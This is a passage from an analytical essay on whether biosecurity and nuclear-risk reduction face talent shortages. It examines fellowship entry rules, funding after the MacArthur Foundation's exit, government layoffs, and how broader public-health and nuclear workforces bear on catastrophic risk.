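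Kaufman also replied to the student's essay, acknowledging that SecureBio had mostly hired senior people but noting that one of its open engineering jobs required only two years' experience and no further degree. Two years is much less than the five to ten the student feared, but it still excludes someone who has just graduated.

SecureBio does seem to work hard to fill a post once it has the money. After a grant from Open Philanthropy, its detection team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, advertised four jobs and offered up to $6,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. It also offered a referral bonus for the later engineering job. Employers with plenty of good applicants would have little reason to pay for referrals, so the bonuses are some evidence of an economic shortage of experienced specialists.

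Pay and conditions are harder to interpret. SecureBio's *Metagenomics Scientist* posting, which closed in February 2026, offered $130,000 to $150,000 for in-person work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, without visa sponsorship. Not offering sponsorship suggests that SecureBio expected to find someone suitable already in the country, though sponsorship can also be too slow or expensive for a small nonprofit. A single salary does not show whether pay is rising, and employers in the field rarely say how many people apply for a job or how long it takes to fill.

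### Who can apply for a fellowship

Fellowships are the usual bridge between a course and a job, and their entry rules differ widely.

| Programme | Who can apply | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, 2027 class | People with a master's or doctorate, doctoral students, or people with three years' relevant experience | 25 in the 2026 class |
| Brown University Pandemic Center, placements in Africa | People with a graduate qualification, normally with at least five years' further training or experience | At least 5 in 2026 |
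| Pivotal's Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | Anyone aged 18 or over | At least 20 |
| AIxBio Research Fellowship, Cambridge | Anyone aged 18 or over | Not stated |

The first set of rules comes from Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* and the second from Brown University Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement*. The student's essay cites two more programmes with high entry standards. The Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons requires applicants to have a graduate degree or be enrolled in a doctorate. The Horizon Fellowship places people in American policy jobs. It strongly prefers applicants with a graduate degree or several years' experience for posts in Congress and the executive branch, but it has a junior track at think tanks.

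The programmes open to beginners are mostly newer, and several come from organisations that began by training people for AI safety. Pivotal ran its first biodefence fellowship in 2026 and listed strong undergraduates among the people it wanted. *AIxBio Research Fellowship* describes a ten-week programme whose only formal restriction is an age limit. MATS, a research training programme that added a biosecurity track in 2026, tells applicants it learns more from their reasoning than from their credentials.

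Beginners may not get in even when entry rules are open. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* lists graduate students as the target level for the Cambridge programme. The new fellowships last only nine or ten weeks, so they mainly add places at the second of the student's three steps. Unless employers create junior posts at the same rate, more fellows will finish each year and compete for the same few jobs. Pivotal offers strong projects up to two months of further funding, which only postpones the problem.

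Two fellowships have published their number of applicants. More than 270 people applied for the 25 places in the 2026 Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity class, so about 9 per cent were accepted (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity*, 2025). The programme is part-time, and those accepted included staff of the CDC, the European Commission, RAND and SecureBio. Many applicants probably already worked in or near the field and wanted contacts and training, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people were looking for work.

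The Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship, for early-career scientists from the Global South, was far more competitive. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, chose 20 fellows in 2025 from more than 2,400 applications (under 1%). The three-month fellowship consists of online workshops and a visit to Geneva. Such a programme will attract many people who would never move countries for a biosecurity job, or whom employers would not consider. Still, with so many applicants, a general lack of interest is unlikely to explain any shortage of junior staff.

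### Leaders, junior staff, supervisors or money

The best-supported shortage is of founders and project leaders. Funders consistently report it and are spending money to find such people. Coefficient Giving has recommended a grant to Renaissance Philanthropy for a biosecurity accelerator, which took applications from around the world in August and September 2026. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, is piloting a fellowship to find entrepreneurs. Lin BL (2026), in *Announcing the Oxford Biosecurity Group Talent Database*, invited people who want to lead projects or start organisations to join a list of potential leaders. These efforts are stronger evidence than Bakerlee's wish list alone.

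However, a shortage of leaders may not be unique to biosecurity. In the interview with Snyder-Beattie, Wiblin mentioned a common view in Silicon Valley that there are always more promising businesses to start than people able to start them. An unclaimed project also differs from a job vacancy, because money becomes available once a funder trusts a particular person to do the work. The number of openings therefore depends partly on how strict the funder is. If Coefficient Giving turned away 30 people who wanted to lead projects, it could describe this as a shortage of good leaders, though the people it rejected would say that money was short.

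Money seems less scarce than it was. Coefficient Giving opened its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals to anyone, and says on its site that it is eager to fund people who want to change careers. Snyder-Beattie reports that some of the field's leading people entered with such a grant. A technical expert interviewed by Franz and Alexanian recalled that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had reduced the money immediately available. The improvement is uneven. ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, has had to shrink. Four of its former volunteers went on to paid jobs in biosecurity, so the cuts affected an organisation that had been helping newcomers enter the field.

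Supervisors also seem to be scarce. After helping to launch nearly three mentored research programmes, sharmaayushmaan considers the availability of mentors the biggest limit on any such programme. Pivotal named 17 mentors for a cohort of at least 20. By comparison, 30 or fewer people may work on defence-in-depth, although some of the mentors work in neighbouring areas. Max Görlitz, one of the 17, commented that helping others do good work might now matter more than Görlitz's own research. Less experienced people can provide some of the support. The advertisement *Biosecurity Research Manager* was for someone early in their career to guide 8 to 12 fellows, but such a manager can't replace a specialist who knows which research questions are worth asking.

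The case for a shortage of junior staff is weak. In a recruiting post, sharmaayushmaan suggests that students organise events, start campus groups, write for student newspapers and persuade older people to change careers. These activities might help the field considerably, but they are not jobs. sharmaayushmaan also writes that there is an unmet need for people at every career stage, but this is a needs gap, and nobody has yet budgeted for most of the junior part.

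More leaders would probably create more junior jobs. The respirator project also needs people in manufacturing, product design and communications, and a permanent chief executive could recruit them. In the meantime, a newcomer may have to create an opening. One commenter on sharmaayushmaan's post had no plans to work in biosecurity, but made a very basic tool for checking customers who order DNA and showed it to a specialist. That led to a year-long project with a colleague, and experts advised them because so few others were prioritizing the problem. At the end of the year, the commenter was thinking of leaving the field for work that seemed even more neglected.

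## Funding and hiring in nuclear-risk reduction

Money for catastrophic biosecurity seems easier to find than it was a few years ago, but money for nuclear-risk reduction has become harder to find, largely because the MacArthur Foundation, a big American charity, left the nuclear field. MacArthur had paid for policy research, training and unofficial talks between experts from rival countries for more than three decades. Most non-governmental jobs in the field depend on a few such foundations, so many jobs can be at risk when one leaves.

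### MacArthur's exit

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear weapons one of its four "big bets", which were ambitious, time-limited programmes. It wanted to end the production and stockpiling of the material that fuels these weapons. The programme's head, Valerie Chang, explains in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the foundation could see no "line of sight" to that goal. She also credits the grantees with keeping communication open between governments and producing credible policy proposals. Hardly any programme could have met such a target, so MacArthur's decision to wind down its funding is weak evidence that the grantees' work was ineffective.

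The MacArthur Foundation spent roughly $30 million on a last round of grants and closed its Nuclear Challenges programme in 2024. According to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), $12.8 million went to ten established organisations to support them while they looked for other donors. Nearly half found some replacement money, but most still doubted they could carry on as before. Another $5.5 million went to 13 grantees that were bringing new people into the field. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

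### How much money the field lost

Estimates of MacArthur's share of private funding range from 30 to 45 per cent. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives the best-documented estimate, based on grant records collected by an association of peace and security funders. *Beyond the Precipice*, a talk that Nuclear Threat Initiative president Joan Rohlfing gave soon after MacArthur announced its exit, contains the highest, 45 per cent. *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, an article by Gross for the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, gives the lowest, 30 per cent.

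| Source | Private funding a year | MacArthur's share | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | $47 million | 32% | Grants on nuclear issues, 2014–2020 |
| Rohlfing | $85 million | 45% | Civil society work, around 2021 |
| Gross | $40–50 million | about 30% | Described as current in 2026 |

Gross's figures are so close to Toma's that they probably describe the same period, before MacArthur left. Rohlfing's are harder to explain. To provide 45 per cent of $85 million, MacArthur would have had to give $38 million a year, about twice its average. It may have awarded several years' funding at once, or the share and the total may come from different calculations. If MacArthur's usual $17–20 million was 45 per cent of the total, the total was about $38–44 million, which is close to Toma's figure.

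MacArthur's average annual funding depends on the years included. Toma gives $15 million a year for 2014 to 2020, or $105 million in total. Inside Philanthropy gives about $20 million a year since 2015, and the foundation's evaluation gives roughly $100 million for 2015 to 2020, or $17 million a year. All three describe much the same grants. Dividing the $20 million average by a 32 per cent share implies that the field received about $60 million a year. Subtracting $15 million from Toma's total leaves $32 million a year after MacArthur's exit.

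Toma expected the actual gap to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, planned to give around $10 million. Toma still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The warning is worth taking seriously partly because MacArthur supported several organisations that had few other major funders, so a new donor with different priorities could replace most of the money without saving them.

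### Who pays in 2026

Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that receives some of its grants. In January 2026 the foundation awarded $8.2 million to 20 organisations, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026).

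Carnegie also leads the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders whose other founding members are Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* gives the consortium's budget as $10.2 million over two years. The consortium announced its first 12 awards, worth $5.44 million, on the same day as Carnegie's grants. Eight of Carnegie's 20 grants helped fund those awards, so the two announcements total about $10.7 million when the overlap is counted once.

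Ploughshares, another long-standing funder, has been shrinking. Ploughshares' *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that its main grants fell by 31 per cent in the year to June 2025, from $4.08 million to $2.82 million, and its total spending fell by 22 per cent. Donations rose from $2.4 million to $3.1 million, but Ploughshares still spent $2.4 million more than it took in and drew on its reserves. Most of its grants were for less than $100,000, and many were for $10,000 or less, which can pay for only part of someone's time.

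These sources total about $13.5 million. The full total for 2026 is certainly higher, because this figure excludes Longview's other grants, smaller foundations and direct gifts. But matching Toma's average for 2014 to 2020 would take about $33 million more, even before adjusting for inflation, and some of the new grants may have to last more than a year.

The best evidence that money limits the field is the number of projects the consortium turned away. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications, so about one in 40 succeeded. Applications take little effort to write, and many may have been poor. However, Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says that the consortium chose the winners from more than $68 million worth of "promising" proposals. It therefore did not fund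 at least $62 million of them, which is more than Toma's estimate of what all private donors gave in a year. Longview is trying to attract donors, so it has a reason to describe the rejected projects generously. Even if only a quarter of them deserved support, they would have needed three times the money available.

### Accounts of hiring

Young people in the field describe a job market that fits these figures. Sean Manning held a Scoville Peace Fellowship, which places early-career people with Washington organisations that work on peace and security. Manning (2026) writes in *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* that nonproliferation and disarmament organisations are "generally not hiring much these days" and that a team often has only one or two people under 27. Manning considered arguing for more junior posts but decided that nobody could easily fund dozens of new salaries.

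Manning focuses mainly on burnout. Remote work isolates junior staff in small, older teams, and Manning fears they will leave. More money would not solve this directly, but it would give junior staff more colleagues their own age. Gross describes narrowing career opportunities and growing barriers to entering and staying in the field. Rohlfing said in the earlier talk that young people were already leaving because they saw no career ladder.

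These are personal accounts, and all three writers want more support for the field. There seems to be no field-wide count of staff, vacancies or applicants to check them against. The closest thing to a survey is MacArthur's evaluation, which draws on interviews with 68 grantees, funders and other experts between late 2022 and mid-2024. It found that the same people had led the field for decades while newcomers struggled to establish themselves. But MacArthur chose many of the organisations involved, and interviews cannot show how many jobs have been lost.

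Ploughshares lists 14 staff in its directory. It welcomed five people in 2025, including a new executive director and a fellow, but says they filled existing roles or roles created by shifting priorities. An organisation can therefore advertise several jobs while its budget shrinks, so a handful of job postings is a poor guide to whether the field is growing.

### Government posts in arms control

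Government used to be the other main employer for people with these skills. In July 2025 the US State Department laid off about 1,100 civil servants and nearly 250 foreign service officers, according to Defense One's *State Department lays off 1,350 employees* (2025). The department was also merging its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reports that one assistant secretary would replace two, and that current and former officials expected the government to lose capacity. The bureaus had already been reorganised four times since the late 1990s, when the government closed its independent arms control agency.

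It is unclear how many of the 1,350 worked on nuclear weapons. In September 2025, eight Democratic members of Congress asked the department for that number. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. John Garamendi, they cited reports that the department had lost senior experts and posts in nuclear testing, verification and multilateral nuclear diplomacy. They also asked which of the remaining officials had ever negotiated with Russia or China. The Steady State (2025), a group critical of the cuts, claimed that nobody with the necessary experience would be left to represent the country in multilateral disarmament talks.

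The State Department does not seem to have based its cuts on which skills it had in excess. In The Foreign Service Journal (2025), one officer describes how the department closed an office that helped keep materials for weapons of mass destruction from Iran and terrorist groups. Equivalent offices in the same bureau kept all their staff, including people still on probation. A year earlier, the department had been recruiting for similar work. Its *Foreign Affairs Officer* posting, online by May 2024, was for a job in multilateral nuclear arms control and used direct-hire authority, which lets agencies skip some of the usual hiring steps when candidates are scarce or the need is urgent. One posting is limited evidence, but it suggests that the government went from seeking such people to dismissing them in little more than a year.

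New applicants to the State Department may have to compete with people it dismissed. Newhouse (2026) reports in *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price* on a bill that would let foreign service officers who were forced out return without retaking the entrance test. If Congress passes it, the department could fill many posts without recruiting anyone new.

Technical work has lost money too. Hinderstein (2025) reports in *Cutting Nuclear Nonproliferation Funding Will Undermine U.S. National Security* that Congress moved $185 million in March 2025 from the National Nuclear Security Administration's nonproliferation programme to its weapons programme. That is about four times what private donors used to give the whole field in a year. The nonproliferation programme develops the tools inspectors would need to verify a future treaty, and Hinderstein warns that the cuts threaten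 this work.

### Scarce experts and unemployed beginners

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired on 5 February 2026, according to IGCC's *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold* (2026). Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. Gross argues that implementing such treaties trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats, in addition to limiting weapons. The people who know how to verify compliance are ageing, and their successors have no treaty to practise on. Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) likewise lists trained personnel and professional relationships among the government's losses.

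Experts can become scarce even while employers turn beginners away. For example, a speciality might have 200 experts, of whom ten retire or leave each year. If employers have money to replace only four of them and 60 qualified graduates apply, the field loses six experts and rejects 56 applicants each year. After ten years it has 140 experts. If governments then open negotiations and need 30 more people with a decade of experience, raising salaries will not produce them quickly, even though hundreds of people had applied to start the training.

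The field currently has a needs gap in expertise and a funding constraint on junior jobs. If governments started hiring negotiators and inspectors again, which could happen suddenly, there would also be an economic shortage of senior people. In December 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that China, Russia and the United States were to discuss nuclear risk reduction. A student who began training now might be ready for a treaty in the 2030s, but there might be no treaty, and the student would have to find a way to earn a living in the meantime.

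When funding is the constraint, a person who joins the field usually adds less than the importance of the work suggests. Suppose a think tank can pay for one research assistant and has five suitable applicants. The person it hires adds only the difference between their work and what the next-best applicant would have done in the job. Winning a grant has a similar effect, since the funder would probably have given the money to another project.

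A donor who pays for a second assistant adds a whole person's work. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) gives $60,000 as an example of a researcher's annual salary and allows up to 15 per cent for overheads. At that rate, a post would cost about $69,000 a year plus benefits. MacArthur's $15 million would have paid for around 200 such posts, though its grants also had to cover senior staff, travel and meetings.

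Some people can contribute more because they don't need the field's funding. A university lecturer or military officer, for example, may be able to work on nuclear risk while on an existing salary. Gross similarly recommends that specialists in climate, AI and global health take account of nuclear risk in their own work. Gross writes that arms control scholars kept their funding after the Cold War by applying their expertise to nonproliferation, which was a greater concern to governments at the time.

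### The case for joining or funding a small field

Supporters of the field can reply that averages are misleading because, as Longview argues, a small circle of decision-makers and their advisers shapes nuclear policy. Franklin Miller's work on American targeting plans shows how much one official can change. Rohlfing adds that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so campaigners need to persuade far fewer governments than they would on climate change. Rohlfing also thinks the field lacks new ideas. If so, a newcomer with an original proposal might have little competition, and the next-best applicant might not do the same work.

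Rohlfing's best example of what a small investment can achieve is Cooperative Threat Reduction, under which the United States helped former Soviet states dispose of their weapons. The programme grew out of Harvard research that Carnegie Corporation funded, and Rohlfing credits it with the dismantlement of more than 13,000 warheads. Inside Philanthropy reports that MacArthur's early grantees also helped create the programme. The breakup of the Soviet Union also gave both sides unusually strong reasons to cooperate. MacArthur later spent about $100 million in less favourable conditions and could not see a path to its main goal.

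The argument works better for a new funder than for a typical new entrant. The consortium's budget is about $5 million a year, so one donor could double it, and there is already a list of promising projects to support. A few million dollars can make a large difference to independent research, even though it would add little to the roughly $3 billion a year that Rohlfing says the US government spends on reducing nuclear risks. Much of the government money goes to securing nuclear material and supporting international inspectors, and officials have little reason to pay outsiders to challenge their own strategy.

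An individual has the strongest case when they bring a skill the field lacks or a project nobody else would attempt. In its second call, the consortium encouraged people early in their careers to apply for grants of $50,000 to $200,000, lasting up to two years. It gave low priority to PhD theses and required training schemes to show how the expertise would reduce nuclear risk. Applications closed in May 2026, with decisions due towards the end of the year.

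## When a broad shortage does bear on catastrophic risk

If someone released an engineered virus, ordinary doctors, laboratory staff and health department epidemiologists would probably be the first to deal with it. A health department too short of staff to investigate measles would struggle with a worse outbreak. Filling its empty posts might reduce catastrophic risk, even if nobody there works mainly on catastrophes. The broad workforce could also affect that risk less directly, if its employers compete with specialist employers for the same people or if it trains future specialists.

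### Preparing for small outbreaks and large ones

Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that health systems usually discover a new disease when several patients arrive with symptoms that doctors can't explain and the standard tests come back negative. The doctors then send a sample to the CDC, which sequences the genetic material in it. Sequencing can happen quickly, and scientists in Wuhan sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases. But the process can fail at the first step, as it did in Seattle, where COVID-19 arrived during the flu season and doctors sent patients home without testing them.

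Each step of an outbreak response needs ordinary staff, and delay lets the outbreak grow. If infections double every three days, a health department that takes an extra week to investigate a cluster will face about five times as many cases.

Franz and Alexanian interviewed anonymous biosecurity experts about common mistakes in the field, and one objected to separating ordinary pandemics from existential threats. The expert argued that the same systems would respond to both, and that failing to control a small outbreak is the most likely way to end up with a large one. Most spending to prepare for the worst case should therefore also help with smaller outbreaks.

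Another expert argues on more practical grounds that governments are unlikely to buy something they may never use, because they rarely fund even useful health measures unless these demonstrably pay for themselves and bring regular benefits that officials can report. An idle warning system also can't be tested properly, and similar systems in daily use fail in unexpected ways. Officials who have never relied on a system may not trust it in an emergency. The expert thinks specialists often reinvent things that people with experience of real outbreaks could have told them about.

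The review article *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* reaches a similar conclusion based on the pathogens involved. Most of the pathogens an attacker might use also cause natural outbreaks, so preparing for the two separately is wasteful. The article also recommends better contingency plans for catastrophic biological risks, which it describes as a small part of the threat but with potentially enormous consequences.

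Specialist work can help ordinary public health in return. SecureBio's detection team looks for all human viruses in wastewater, including those that health departments rarely test for. In one Missouri city, it found about as much influenza C as influenza A, although experts had thought influenza C was rare.

The case that the two shortages overlap is strongest for a disease that makes people visibly ill soon after they catch it. Snyder-Beattie accepts that traditional methods would probably do more than wastewater sequencing to contain such an outbreak. More epidemiologists and laboratory staff would help, whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory.

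### What more staff would not provide

Other experts in the same interviews think ordinary preparation does not address catastrophic risk. One is "witheringly sceptical" of gradual improvements such as hiring more doctors, and prefers measures that could keep deaths below a billion when eight billion lives are threatened. This expert cites COVID-19, in which vaccines saved more lives than anything else. However, health workers still had to give people the vaccine. Another expert says many people in public health rely too heavily on past outbreaks and find it hard to imagine new kinds of attack.

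*The Four Pillars*, a written version of the defence plan that Snyder-Beattie promotes, explains why an attacker might defeat ordinary preparations. One way to prepare is to list the dangerous families of pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs for the worst of them, which works reasonably well against natural outbreaks. But an adversary can choose a pathogen that isn't on the list, or alter a familiar one so that the drugs no longer work. Soviet scientists, for example, developed a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics. The plan therefore relies on defences that don't require knowing the pathogen in advance.

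The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* describes a "wildfire" pandemic as one of two extreme cases. In it, a lethal virus spreads so easily that the people who supply food, water and power die or refuse to go to work. These workers would need much better protective equipment than most of them have now. *The Four Pillars* cites estimates that between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes. Buying 40 million reusable respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, and they would last more than ten years in storage. Hiring the 80,000 missing public health workers would cost about $5.5 billion every year and would not supply any respirators.

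In a "stealth" pandemic, the pathogen spreads with few symptoms and causes severe harm years later. HIV, for example, circulated for decades before doctors identified it in the 1980s. With no unusual cluster of patients, even a fully staffed health department would have nothing to investigate. The proposed solution is pathogen-agnostic detection, or sequencing everything in a sample instead of testing for particular germs. SecureBio argues that this is needed because existing surveillance is often slow and unreliable.

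The technology is not yet good enough. In August 2025, Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year SecureBio's system would be able to detect a new pathogen before 1 per cent of a population had caught it. *The Four Pillars* sets a target of about 0.1 per cent. If infections double every three days, they take about 30 days to spread from 0.1 per cent of the population to everyone, and about 20 days from 1 per cent. Meeting the target would therefore gain ten days, at perhaps ten times the cost. If infections doubled every three months, it would gain ten months.

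Gene synthesis screening, which checks DNA orders, works even earlier, before an attacker has a virus to release. DNA suppliers, software developers and regulators do this work, so hiring epidemiologists would not advance it. Experts disagree about how neglected it is. One told Franz and Alexanian that it was "anti-neglected" and that screening providers were competing somewhat bitterly. Another pointed out that no government had yet made screening compulsory.

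Supporters of specialised work see a more general imbalance. Ruhl's guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, argues that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on public health but neglect the most dangerous threats. According to 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, little existing work addresses how such disasters would most likely begin. Both sources favour moving people or money towards extreme risks, but the examples of respirators and screening support their argument, because a health department could fill every vacancy and still provide neither.

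The specialised tools would still need ordinary staff to be useful. If a detection system catches 60 per cent of stealthy outbreaks in time, but understaffed health departments act quickly on only half of its warnings, the country responds in time to 30 per cent of these outbreaks. Perfect detection would raise this to 50 per cent, while departments that acted quickly on every warning would raise it to 60. Without a detection system, extra staff would achieve nothing against these outbreaks. The better investment therefore depends on which part is currently weaker.

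How much a broad shortage affects catastrophic risk also depends on whether the main danger is natural outbreaks or deliberate attacks. One expert thinks biological weapons don't work very well and that nature produces more contagious pathogens than people can. If that is right, ordinary outbreak control covers most of the risk. Another expert thinks a determined small group could make and use some biological weapons, and notes that the Soviet Union developed smallpox as a weapon even though it could have spread back to Soviet citizens. If deliberate attacks are the main danger, the specialised tools matter more. The interviews don't show which view is more common, since they covered only a few experts the interviewers considered trustworthy.

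### Two epidemiologists

Relevance to catastrophic risk can vary more between individual jobs than between sectors. A wastewater epidemiologist at a state health department helps decide where to collect samples, interprets the results and alerts officials to anything unusual. An oral-health epidemiologist measures tooth decay and gum disease and works out which communities lack dental care. State health departments want more of both, but only the first job involves looking for new outbreaks.

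Even the wastewater job may do little about the worst cases. If the programme tests only for known germs such as influenza and measles, it could miss an engineered virus. The job is much more relevant if the same samples also go to a laboratory for pathogen-agnostic sequencing. An expert interviewed by Franz and Alexanian recommends connecting surveillance programmes that different organisations run for different purposes, because they could share equipment and skills. The expert suggests that a young person could join an existing project and document its costs and benefits.

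If states hired all 54 of the additional wastewater epidemiologists they say they need, and each spent one day a week on pathogen-agnostic detection, the new hires would do the work of about 11 full-time specialists, roughly the size of the SecureBio team working on the problem in 2025. But states planned to fill only five of these posts, which would provide the equivalent of one full-time specialist.

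The oral-health epidemiologist could help in an emergency by using skills in survey design and health data analysis to trace infections or count hospital admissions, and a department with more staff has more people to reassign. But the benefit per person is small, and a statistician from another part of the government might provide it just as well. Reducing tooth decay is a good enough reason for someone to take the job, but its usefulness in an emergency would be a poor reason for someone who mainly cares about catastrophic pandemics to take it.

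### An inspector and a welder

Nuclear jobs differ even more. Safeguards inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to an IAEA vacancy notice, their department exists to make sure that no country diverts declared nuclear material from peaceful use or hides other nuclear activities. An inspector who finds missing material might give governments time to stop a country from building its first bomb. Good welding on a reactor's pipes and pressure vessels makes a local accident less likely, but it does not affect whether anyone builds a bomb or starts a nuclear war.

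Filling welding jobs can increase the need for inspectors, because more welders let countries build more reactors that need inspecting. In *Safeguarding a Nuclear Boom* (2025), NTI expects new reactors to add little to the IAEA's work in countries that already have nuclear weapons, where the agency has fewer responsibilities. It expects a first reactor in a country without nuclear weapons or an established nuclear industry to add much more. Much of the current construction is in countries with nuclear weapons, and NTI thinks the pace of building gives the agency time to prepare.

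But the agency may not have the money to expand. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing safeguards workload and continuing budget constraints. The document is an appeal for resources, which gives the agency a reason to emphasise the strain. Still, if the number of reactors grows and the budget does not, the agency will need more inspectors than it can pay for. Training thousands of welders would widen that gap by allowing more reactors to be built.

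Inspectors have a limited effect too. Their work mainly concerns countries that don't have nuclear weapons, so it does little to stop Russia and the United States from fighting a nuclear war. Someone who thinks such a war is the main danger might prefer a job in arms control to inspection.

### Competition for the same people

A boom in one part of a field can take workers from another. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, argued in 2019 that funding for work on extreme risks was drawing researchers away from the rest of biosecurity. A forum discussion, *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, quotes Lentzos's complaint that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity". Biosecurity also covers natural disease, laboratory accidents and careless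 research, and Lentzos considers global catastrophes among the least likely dangers. Lentzos feared that one rich funder could permanently narrow what researchers study and how governments respond, and noted that Open Philanthropy had gained influence faster than scholars could examine its effects.

Conversations with biosecurity researchers, reported in the discussion, give some support for this. The researchers were excited about the new money but uneasy about how suddenly it had changed what was easy to fund, and some established researchers had switched to catastrophic risks. This evidence is second-hand and includes no numbers, but it comes from people who had seen the change.

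One commenter, who advises philanthropists, replied that every funder influences what researchers study, including governments, which often think only as far as the next election. The commenter also asked why Open Philanthropy shouldn't fund other biosecurity work too. That would answer part of the criticism, but not the complaint that its funding absorbs experienced researchers, who can't work on everything at once.

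An unlikely catastrophe may still be worth spending money to prevent, depending on how unlikely it is and how many people it would kill. An event with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. If the chance is one in ten million, the average falls to 100. Lentzos doubts that terrorists have the skill or the desire to use biological weapons on that scale, and is more concerned about governments. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely an attack is and whether research can prevent it.

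The specialist field is too small to have caused the shortage in health departments. Even if all of the roughly 160 people in Chris Bakerlee's estimate had come from American state and local departments, those departments would have lost less than 0.1 per cent of their staff. Losing a few people would affect a university group or a think tank much more. If 20 people understand how to strengthen the ban on biological weapons and ten of them move to another subject, diplomats will find it much harder to get advice.

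In the nuclear field, the larger sector is more likely to draw workers away from the smaller one. Trevor Findlay, who studies the IAEA, predicted in an interview with Mintz that growth in the nuclear industry would draw talent away from the agency. Inspection and reactor work both require people who understand nuclear material and how plants handle it. According to e-mc2.gr's *Nuclear energy jobs rise but skills shortages threaten new builds*, nearly 60 per cent of nuclear companies in an International Energy Agency survey reported high or very high competition for workers, including from government agencies. Average pay in nuclear power is also about 50 per cent higher than in other kinds of electricity generation.

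Past staffing figures give less reason to worry. GAO found that contractors at the National Nuclear Security Administration generally had as many staff as planned from fiscal year 2018 to 2022. Their attrition rates were similar to those in government, apart from a rise during the pandemic. But GAO also reported that the agency itself faced intense competition for federal staff. The contractor data mostly cover people who make weapons and predate most of the recent plans for new reactors, so they can't rule out the drain that Findlay predicts.

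Only shortages in some occupations would bear on catastrophic risk. A shortage of nuclear engineers is more likely to draw inspectors away from the IAEA than a shortage of welders. An ambitious nuclear building programme could require twice as many nuclear engineers as the United States now has. The IAEA would then have to compete with companies that can pay more, though it might eventually have more candidates than before if universities expanded their courses in response.

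Layoffs have the opposite effect, because they leave more people looking for work. The US health department abruptly dismissed thousands of employees on 1 April 2025 (Sonde 2025, *Strengthening Biosecurity Efforts Without the Federal Government*). A recruiter quoted in BioSpace's *Guessing Game* said that each drug industry job drew three times as many applicants as a couple of years before. Layoffs were part of the reason, but new software also lets people apply for more jobs at once.

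The number of dismissals overstates how many people specialist employers could hire. About 1,300 CDC employees received layoff notices one weekend in October 2025, but the government reportedly reinstated half of them the next day (PBS News Hour, *How the latest round of federal layoffs could impact public health*). Some people who did lose their jobs have skills that don't transfer easily. Former National Institutes of Health employees said their research was too specific to interest private companies (Rogelberg 2025, *Fired NIH workers fear bleak job prospects in the private sector*). They might also be a poor fit for a philanthropist hiring someone to run a respirator project.

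But the specialist field is so small that very few departing epidemiologists could change its job market. If only 2 per cent of the 1,020 epidemiologists that state health departments expected to lose applied for work on worst-case pandemics, employers would have about 20 additional experienced candidates, equal to an eighth of everyone in Bakerlee's estimate. That could help an employer that needs someone who has managed an outbreak, but it would make it harder for a new graduate to get the same job.

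### Ordinary jobs as training

An ordinary job can also prepare someone for specialised work. Many biosecurity employers prefer experienced applicants, and a health department can teach a graduate how to investigate an outbreak, handle confidential data and persuade officials to act. 80,000 Hours lists public health and epidemiology among the backgrounds relevant to biosecurity, and says that people who change direction later in their careers rarely need to retrain completely.

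Some training programmes teach skills that are useful in both routine public health and work on biological catastrophe. *Strategies and Opportunities to Improve Community Health through Advanced Molecular Detection* describes fellowships in bioinformatics and genomic epidemiology that the CDC runs with the Association of Public Health Laboratories. A fellow who learns to use bacterial genes to track food poisoning could later look for unfamiliar viruses in wastewater. The fellow would still have to learn new things for the second job, but probably fewer than someone trained in workplace wellness would.

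In biosafety, the prevention of laboratory accidents, such a route can end before it reaches research. An expert told Franz and Alexanian that biosafety officers usually start either in general health and safety or as laboratory scientists. The expert thinks the best ones finish a master's degree or PhD in biology before moving into safety. They learn how laboratories work and could use that knowledge to study why accidents happen. But the expert says there are no real careers in biosafety research yet, so an officer who wants to do it may not find a job.

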